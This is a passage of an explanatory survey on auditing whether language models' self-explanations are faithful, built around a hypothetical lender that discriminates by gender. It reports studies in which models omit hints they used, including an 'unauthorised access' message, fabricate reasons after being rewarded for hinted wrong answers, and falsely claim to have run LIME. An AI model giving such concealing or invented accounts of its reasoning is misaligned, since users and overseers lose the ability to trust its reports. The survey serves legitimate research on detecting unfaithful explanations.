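An auditor might get a better counterfactual by first asking the model which features mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues tested this with a rationale-guided condition, in which the model lists the words that caused the classification, then writes a counterfactual by changing only those words. For a review that calls a film "dull" and "predictable", it would list those two words and replace them with praise.

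They compared this with a plain request for a counterfactual and with a chat-history condition, in which the model classifies and edits the text in a single conversation. The rationale-guided edits looked best of the three. They stayed closest to the original wording in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. Also in 15 of 20, they had the largest share of changes to words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

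The paper says that naming the evidence first lowers the flip rate, but its detailed results are more mixed. Averaging the published rates gives:

| Average flip rate | Plain request | Chat history | Evidence named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more | 90% | 91% | 84% |
| All other models | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| All ten models | 62% | 65% | 63% |

Naming the evidence first did better than the plain request in 11 of the 20 combinations, but worse for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. The largest Llama model did not show this drop. Chat history had the highest flip rate of the three methods in 12 combinations.

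The wording of the prompts may account for some of chat history's advantage. In the other two conditions, the prompt says that the text "was classified" a certain way, without telling the model that the classification was its own, and asks for an edit that would change the classifier's prediction. Only the chat-history condition includes the model's earlier answer.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking for the evidence first, but the share of valid counterfactuals fell in 30 of their 42 combinations of model and dataset, rose in 11 and stayed the same in one.

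Together, the two studies give little reason to expect that naming the evidence first will make a counterfactual more reliable. Doing so can make it more persuasive, since people find an explanation more plausible when it changes the words they would have chosen. It also undermines the comparison between a stated reason and a counterfactual, because a model that follows the instruction changes only words it has just listed. The two statements then have a feature in common whether or not either is true. An auditor who wants to compare them should ask for each in a separate session.

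### Rankings and counterfactuals that disagree

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. A lender does this when it matches an applicant to a credit file.

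On ten datasets, the researchers asked each model for a decision, a score for every feature, and a counterfactual. They did this for whole fields, such as the price, and for single words. They used three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared the models' explanations with those from outside methods, which run the model on many altered records.

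To test a ranking, they removed the highest-scoring features in stages, from 10% to 90%, and measured how accurate the model's decisions remained. If the ranking is good, accuracy collapses early, so the area under the accuracy curve is small. The results for whole fields were:

| | Self-explanations | Outside methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
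| Valid counterfactuals | 63–81% | 82–100% |

One outside method, CERTA, reached 100% on every dataset because it tests its counterfactuals as it builds them. It copies values from other records into one of the two being compared until the decision flips.

The models' rankings also changed with the prompt. When Claude or Llama ranked features for the same decision under different prompts, the rank correlation between that model's rankings was often between 0 and 0.5. For GPT-5, the correlation averaged about 0.6. A model's ranking of fields often had almost no relationship to the ranking implied by its scores for the words in those fields.

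To compare rankings with counterfactuals, Teofili and colleagues calculated

alignment = (total score of the features the counterfactual changes) / (total score of all features)

For whole fields, the best-aligned model averaged 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the prompt, the next averaged 0.28 to 0.43, and Llama averaged 0.06 to 0.34. The paper's text and chart are inconsistent about whether the best-aligned model was Claude or GPT-5. For single words, no average exceeded 0.25, and at most 5% of the words a counterfactual changed were among the model's own top-ranked words.

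Even correct explanations can have low alignment, so low alignment does not prove that either explanation is false. For example, A's exact Shapley scores under the original formula are +0.208 for income and −0.292 each for employment and gender, and the true counterfactual changes only her employment. The alignment is −0.292 / −0.375 = 0.78, but it falls to 0.292 / 0.792 = 0.37 if we ignore the signs, as someone reading the scores as a ranking might. The results of removing features and rerunning counterfactuals are better evidence against the self-explanations, because those tests compare each claim with the model's behaviour.

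Claude's feature rankings were less reliable when its decision was wrong, which is when an explanation matters most. With two of the three prompts, the area under the curve was almost 0.5 larger for wrong decisions than for right ones. Worked examples reduced the difference to 0.09. The difference was small for the other two models.

The researchers also asked each model how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Claude consistently said it had used a rule of thumb, giving positive scores to fields that differed and negative scores to fields that matched, and had not run LIME in full. GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but in several replies it called its scores "illustrative placeholders" or attributed them to a rule of thumb. Llama described different methods for different records.

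The researchers concluded that none of the models had run a procedure like LIME. So if an auditor asks a language model which method and settings it used, the answer is another self-explanation, which may be as false as the scores.

### Using a self-explanation to guide a search

Outside methods are more reliable but expensive, because each altered record requires another run of the language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer, which uses the self-explanations only to decide where to search:

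1. It asks the model to rank the features under each of the three prompts.
2. It keeps the features that appear most often near the top, up to half of the fields or five words.
3. If the scores of those features add up to less than a threshold, it includes more.
4. It runs an outside method such as CERTA, altering only the features it kept.

Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good as those of the outside methods alone, and the CERTA version produced only valid counterfactuals. The paper's summary says Ellmer cut costs by up to tenfold, while its results section reports ten to a hundred times fewer tokens. Asking the model alone was still cheapest.

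This is a sensible use of an unreliable explanation, because Ellmer's outside search tests each suggestion before accepting it. A poor suggestion usually just wastes some queries. But if the lender's model leaves gender off its list of important features, an auditor whose search is confined to that list will not try changing it. Ellmer widens its search when the scores are low, but a model could omit gender and still give income and employment high scores. An auditor looking for a concealed feature should always include it in the search, whatever the model reports.

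### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

All these tests treat the self-explanation as a claim about the model. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) instead compares how a model produces its answer with how it produces its explanation, using a measure called CC-SHAP to test whether the same words influenced both. CC-SHAP works for both prose and structured explanations.

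CC-SHAP estimates a Shapley score for each word or part of a word in the input, showing how much it raised or lowered the probability of the answer. It divides each score by the sum of their absolute values to get that word's share. It repeats this for every word in the model's explanation and averages the resulting shares. The final score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

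For A's rejection, the shares under the original formula would be −0.26 for income, +0.37 for employment and +0.37 for gender. The signs are reversed from her earlier scores because these shares concern rejection instead of approval. If the explanation depended only on the employment entry, its shares would be 0, 1 and 0. The CC-SHAP score would then be

0.37 / √(0.26² + 0.37² + 0.37²) = 0.63

A low score can therefore show that the model used different information for its explanation than for its decision. But a high score doesn't show that the explanation is true, because CC-SHAP doesn't check the explanation's content against how the model decided. Suppose the model gives women short employment as the only reason, and gives men a different one. Gender would then influence both the decision and the stated reason. If all three entries influenced both in the same proportions, the score would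 be a perfect 1, even though the letter to A conceals the role of gender.

Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, since a model could give consistent outputs while using different internal processes to answer and to explain. They tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families, with 100 examples for each task. On the three tasks reported in the main text, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. Models trained for chat usually scored higher than the versions without that training, and model size made no clear difference.

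Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP can distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one when they already knew which was which. They made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both answer that Rihanna is not a singer, but they gave one version the false information that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

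For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP identified the faithful one in 34.5% to 89.8% of cases across four tasks and two models. Six of the eight results were between 46% and 56%, close to guessing. Both extremes came from a task about capital cities, where the researchers' checks suggested that the false information had often not taken effect, so neither is strong evidence. None of the seven measures tested beat guessing on every task with both models.

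These CC-SHAP results cover only two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, because the measure was too slow for the study's larger models. It took Parcalabescu and Frank about four minutes per example. CC-SHAP also requires the probabilities the model assigns to words, which commercial providers often withhold. Despite these problems, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes it among its faithfulness metrics for quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory.

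## Free-text reasons given by language models

Most people who ask a language model for a reason get an answer in prose. Suppose the lender's model tells applicant A that her income is good, but that she hasn't been in her job long enough to be a safe borrower. This reply contains no scores to recompute and no changed input to resubmit. A would reasonably infer that gender played no part, though the reply doesn't state this. To test the reply, an auditor has to turn it into a claim about how the model behaves and check that claim with queries.

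A model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Text written before the answer is called a chain of thought, and reasoning models are language models trained to write long ones. A chain of thought may seem more trustworthy than a later justification because the answer seems to follow from it, but it can still omit something that influenced the answer. Outside auditors may also not see all of it, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

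### Planting a hint

An auditor can add an influence to the input and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this approach in 2023. They gave language models tasks designed to sway their answers, for example by suggesting an answer, and found that the models' explanations could omit the influence.

Anthropic applied the approach to two reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were neutral, such as that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that gave the answer and told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a model had used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

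| Share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints such as the unauthorised access message | 41% | 19% |

Chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often when the questions were harder.

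If removing the hint reliably reverses the answer, the hint is part of every sufficient reason for that answer, as gender is for A's rejection. A chain of thought that omits the hint is therefore incomplete, even if its arguments are sensible.

The percentages are less informative about ordinary decisions. Anthropic notes that real tasks rarely include hints, and that its questions may have been easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relied on. The percentages also depend on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a text mentions the hint.

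An auditor could plant a note in applicant A's file saying that the branch manager recommends approval. If the model approved her and didn't mention the note, its explanations would clearly be unreliable. But if it did mention the note, the auditor still wouldn't know whether it would mention gender if that had influenced the decision, because models may learn to report one kind of influence and not another.

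### Contradictory reasons for reversed questions

An auditor can also find false reasons without planting anything in the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They kept only pairs for which answering yes to both, or no to both, would be a contradiction.

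Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, giving the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, this time giving the reason that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model applied neither consistently.

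The researchers tested 4,834 pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on was the one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

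The last two conditions help to separate a systematic bias from plain ignorance. A selection of the results shows how much the models differed:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
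| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

We can't compare these rates with those from the hint study. Anthropic looked only at answers that a hint had influenced, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many that a model answered correctly.

The models may have chosen an answer first and then found an argument for it. Or the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts then lead to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first interpretation because the errors were systematic and the models' internal values partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began, but they acknowledge that they have not established which came first. Either way, a reader who saw only one of the two arguments would get a false picture of how the model decides.

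Some of the measured unfaithfulness was due to chance. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions for unfaithfulness. More thinking did not always reduce unfaithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithfulness rose slightly when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, because it made up reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

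This test would not expose a lender's model that consistently favours men. The model would answer yes if an auditor asked whether a man was a better risk than an otherwise identical woman, and no if the auditor asked whether the woman was a better risk than the man. Those answers don't contradict each other, whatever reasons the model gave for them.

### Changing one concept and counting mentions

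To find a consistent bias, an auditor has to change the suspected feature itself. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. In one explanation after the swap, it treated the older candidate's age as an advantage because it suggested experience.

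They turned this comparison into a general measure for what they call concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders. For each concept, they calculate two numbers. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when that concept changes and everything else stays the same. If P is the probability of an answer after the change and Q its probability before, then

causal effect = sum, over all possible answers, of P × ln(P / Q)

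averaged over the concept's alternative values. For gender in the nurse example, this gives

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42

A concept with no influence scores 0. The second number, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed questions. It is also 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that have the largest effects.

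The researchers also used questions from a test for social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined.

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
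| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The correlation calculated directly from the three pairs of numbers is −0.50. The published figure is −0.34 because the researchers' statistical model also uses data from the other questions in the dataset.

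GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Mentioning wealth had apparently triggered its training to avoid potentially harmful answers, an influence its explanations omitted. GPT-3.5 showed this pattern too, as well as a bias that its explanations did not reveal. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, it was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent.

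Across 30 such questions, average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this ranking is not reliable. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

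*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) also correlates the size of each factor's effect with how often explanations mention that factor, arguing that explanations should mention significant factors more often than insignificant ones. An explanation that repeated A's entire application would mention every influence on the decision without showing her which ones mattered.

These correlational tests let an auditor check claims of relevance against counterfactuals. An explanation that cites a concept implies that the concept is relevant, and the edited question tests whether it is. For A, changing only her gender reverses the decision, so an explanation that never mentions gender would score badly.

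For applicant B, the tests miss the role of gender, as the necessity score described earlier does, and would count an explanation that omits it as faithful. Matton and colleagues suggest that future work change several concepts at once to handle correlated concepts. This would also reveal the role of gender in B's case.

### Whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

Tests that rely on models following hints or contradicting themselves become less informative as models stop making those mistakes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, which said the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Newer Claude models do still follow some hints, though less often when the hinted answer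 is wrong.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also use tools that read a model's internal values to investigate questions such as whether the model noticed that it was being tested but didn't write this down. It adds that the cards hedge most of these findings because nobody knows the true answers.

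Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the model to make a mistake. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better able to predict what the model will do with similar inputs. This property is called simulatability. An observer sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a related input, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

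NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it misled the observer.

For example, six kinds of applicant differ from A in one or two features. The lender's original formula approves three of them and rejects the other three. An observer who knows only that A was rejected might predict rejection for all six and be right about three. Now suppose the explanation says that the lender approves only people with a high income and long employment. The observer would be right about five, so

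NSG = (5/6 − 3/6) / (1 − 3/6) = 0.67

This is a high score for a fabricated explanation. The only case the observer still predicts wrongly is the man with a high income and short employment, which is the one case that would reveal the role of gender. An auditor should therefore look at which predictions failed as well as the score.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In the tabular datasets, the second input was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoided the implausible cases that artificial edits can create. Five language models served as observers, at least three of which were also among the 18.

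On average, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). Average NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no measurable help or were misleading.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

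One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a vehicle that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

GPT-5.2's principle effectively means that equal numbers guarantee inaction, and the swapped case is a counterexample. But the study recorded only one answer to each input, so an auditor would need to repeat both questions to rule out a chance result.

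Most misleading explanations did not seem to hide this kind of bias. When the models predicted income, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education made one about 1.4 times as likely according to the paper's text, or 1.6 times according to its chart. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task.

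### What a gain in prediction measures

An explanation might help an observer even if it contains no special information about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The observers did better with the model's own explanations.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other models' explanations |
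|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was consistent and statistically clear, but the table shows that it was small, since explanations from unrelated models provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Another model could therefore have used the question and the answer to work out most of what the observers learned. A self-explanation could be very useful by this measure and still reveal little more about the model than a well-informed guess would.

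The size of the gain also depends on the test questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. They created related questions in ways such as replacing a key term ("Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car), changing a quantity ("all birds" became "some birds") or adding background facts, and compared these with questions that a language model had written freely.

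Explanations generally helped both people and the two language models that acted as judges predict the answers, but no type of question gave the largest gain every time. For the weaker judge, replacing a key term gave the largest gain in four of six settings. For the stronger judge, changing a quantity was among the best and most stable methods. When facts were added, explanations had little room to improve the stronger judge's predictions. It already predicted 62.7% of the answers without explanations, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

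The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. Judges could decline to guess, so accuracy may have risen partly because they declined less often. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as chains of thought.

A provider that reports a simulatability score should therefore state which changes it tested and who made the predictions. Our lender could get an excellent score by testing only changes to income and employment among women, because the false rule predicts every decision correctly for them. An auditor should choose the changes and include the features people have reason to worry about.

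### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs, and the researchers give three reasons why such comparisons can mislead:

- Language models are not deterministic, so the same input can produce different answers and different explanations.
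- Small changes that mean nothing to a person, such as removing a comma, can alter the answer.
- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still classify the sentiment of a text after all its emotional words have been removed.

Random variation and sensitivity to wording are good reasons to test more carefully. An auditor can ask each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did with 50 responses per question, and measure how much the answers vary when only the wording changes. If rewording an application changes the decision as often as changing the applicant's gender does, the auditor has no evidence that gender matters.

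Mayne and colleagues estimated how much randomness in two models' answers limited their NSG scores. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved an NSG of at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The third reason supports the tests more than it undermines them. If an explanation attributes a model's answer to certain words, but the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation is probably wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

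Their more basic objection is that a language model, which produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, has no separate access to information about how it reached that answer. They would rather treat self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, and judge them by whether they help people make good decisions. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor.

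This is a sensible use when a person makes the decision, but here the model has made it and A wants to know why. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so even a useful explanation still needs to be tested for faithfulness.

The case for simulatability is that it tests what users need without assuming anything about introspection. If A wants to reapply, she needs to know what the model will do when her circumstances change. It doesn't matter to her whether the model found the answer by examining itself or by guessing well. If she wants to challenge the rejection, she needs to know what the model would have done with a man in her position, so predictions that are good only on average are not enough. Prediction is a suitable standard for both purposes, as long as the test includes the cases that matter to her.

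### Training models to explain themselves

Training a model to get more answers right does not reliably make its explanations faithful. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its chain of thought and so mention hints more often. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

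In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented arguments for the wrong answer instead. The reward depended only on the answer, so the models had no incentive to report the hint.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the explanation itself. Their method has four steps:

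1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and also the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought for the first version and predicts the answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its chain of thought, for instance to state that the hint influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
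4. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

They scored the results with a measure that penalises both missed influences and false reports of influence:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

This prevents a model from scoring well by attributing every answer to the hint. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the simulator detected 87% of influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of other cases.

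Users could still influence the trained model. One question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, its explanation was much more informative. It argued that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no.

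An auditor with only query access can try a weaker version of this method by describing the simulation test in the prompt. Hase and Potts found that this made a chat model's explanations more informative, though training worked far better.

A model can also become easier to predict without its explanations improving. Hase and Potts checked for this with a simulator that was given the model's answers but not its chains of thought. With hints, this simulator did no better after training, so the improvement came from the explanations.

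The results were weaker when the hints were replaced with more varied changes, such as asking about a different substance or for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the chains of thought had become more helpful. On the other two, the simulator also improved when it did not see the chains of thought, which means that the model's answers had become more consistent. A model can become more consistent without becoming more honest about its reasons. If the lender's model came to reject every woman, it would be easier to predict, whatever reasons it gave.

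Training carried over to new hints in favour of an answer, but hardly helped with hints against one. For another model, the score rose from 34% to 72% with hints in favour and from 53% to 57% with hints against. Training with hints also did not carry over to the more varied changes. The models may have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than to explain their decisions in general.

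Karvonen and colleagues trained models on more realistic examples. They built a program called CHIVE, in which one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

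The researchers then trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and on planted hints, which the training had not included. But they did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable outside model that read the same conversations.

The researchers also tested for self-knowledge by training two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result differs from the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models on different tasks. Together they suggest that any special access models have to their own reasons contributes little to performance on these tests.

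Training the models to write explanations in prose improved the larger Qwen model's accuracy at attributing its answers to planted hints from 59% to 68%, but did not improve the smaller model's. On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer were often wrong.

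## What access to a model's internals adds

Querying a model shows what output it gives for an input, but not how it computes that output. Different procedures can give the same output for every input, so a false explanation can be consistent with the results of every possible query.

### Two programs for one rule

Suppose the lender could run its rule as either of two programs:

- The points program gives 2 points for a high income, 1 for long employment and 1 for being a man. It approves anyone with at least 3 points.
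- The two-rule program checks gender first. It approves a man if his income is high, and a woman if her income is high and her employment is long.

Both programs approve the same three of the eight kinds of applicant, so they compute the same function f. Counterfactuals, sufficient reasons and minimal change sets depend only on f and the applicant's input. SHAP scores also depend on how common each kind of applicant is, and LIME scores on how the method alters the input, but neither depends on the steps a program uses to calculate f. An auditor would therefore get identical results from the two programs on every test, even after submitting all eight inputs.

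If applicant A asks whether her gender affected the decision, the answer is yes for both programs, because changing it reverses her rejection under either one. But the correct explanation of how the lender reached the decision depends on which program it used. "You scored 2 points and needed 3" is true only of the points program, and "You failed our rule for women" is true only of the two-rule program. Someone has to read the code to find out whether the lender wrote a stricter rule for women.

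Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that many faithfulness tests rely on an assumption, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". The lender's two programs show that this assumption can fail even when a model's answers never vary from run to run.

The procedure also matters when an auditor can't try every input. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example of adding two five-digit numbers, which allows ten billion sums. In the rarest type, such as 55555 + 44445, a carry passes through every digit. This happens in 0.002% of cases, so an auditor would need to test about 230,000 random sums for a 99% chance of including one. An auditor who could see how the program handles carries would check that case directly. Similarly, thousands of queries could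 miss a line of code that rejects everyone from one small village, but someone who read the code carefully would find it.

### Scrambling the weights

Some attribution methods use a model's internals. Guided Backpropagation, for example, starts from an image classifier's output and works back through the network's layers to the pixels, discarding negative signals on the way. It produces a saliency map, a picture that highlights the highest-scoring pixels.

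A saliency map computed from a network's weights doesn't necessarily reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, one group of layers at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change.

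| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradients, GradCAM | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map stayed the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The object stayed visible, but the signs of the scores changed |

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and could only guess the labels of new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

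A method that fails the test on one task may still be useful on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method can also pass and still misdescribe the model, since passing only shows that its explanations depend on the weights. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for a new type of image classifier.

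An auditor who had the lender's model and its explanation program could test the rejection letters by scrambling the model's weights and generating the letters again. If the new letters gave much the same reasons, those reasons would depend little on the model.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a sum it gets right. They worked in four steps:

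1. They trained a second, more readable network to reproduce what many of the model's layers compute. This replacement network works with internal features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. (These are not the same as the features of an applicant.) The largest version had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active at a time.
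2. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each internal feature.
3. For 36 + 59, they calculated how much each active internal feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drew the strongest contributions as a graph.
4. They changed some of these internal features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The graph showed parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another computed the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together they gave 95.

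The interventions supported this account, though not in every detail. When the researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size path and left the last digit unchanged. We might expect 98 if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" would suggest 92, from adding 6 to itself, but the model answered 91.

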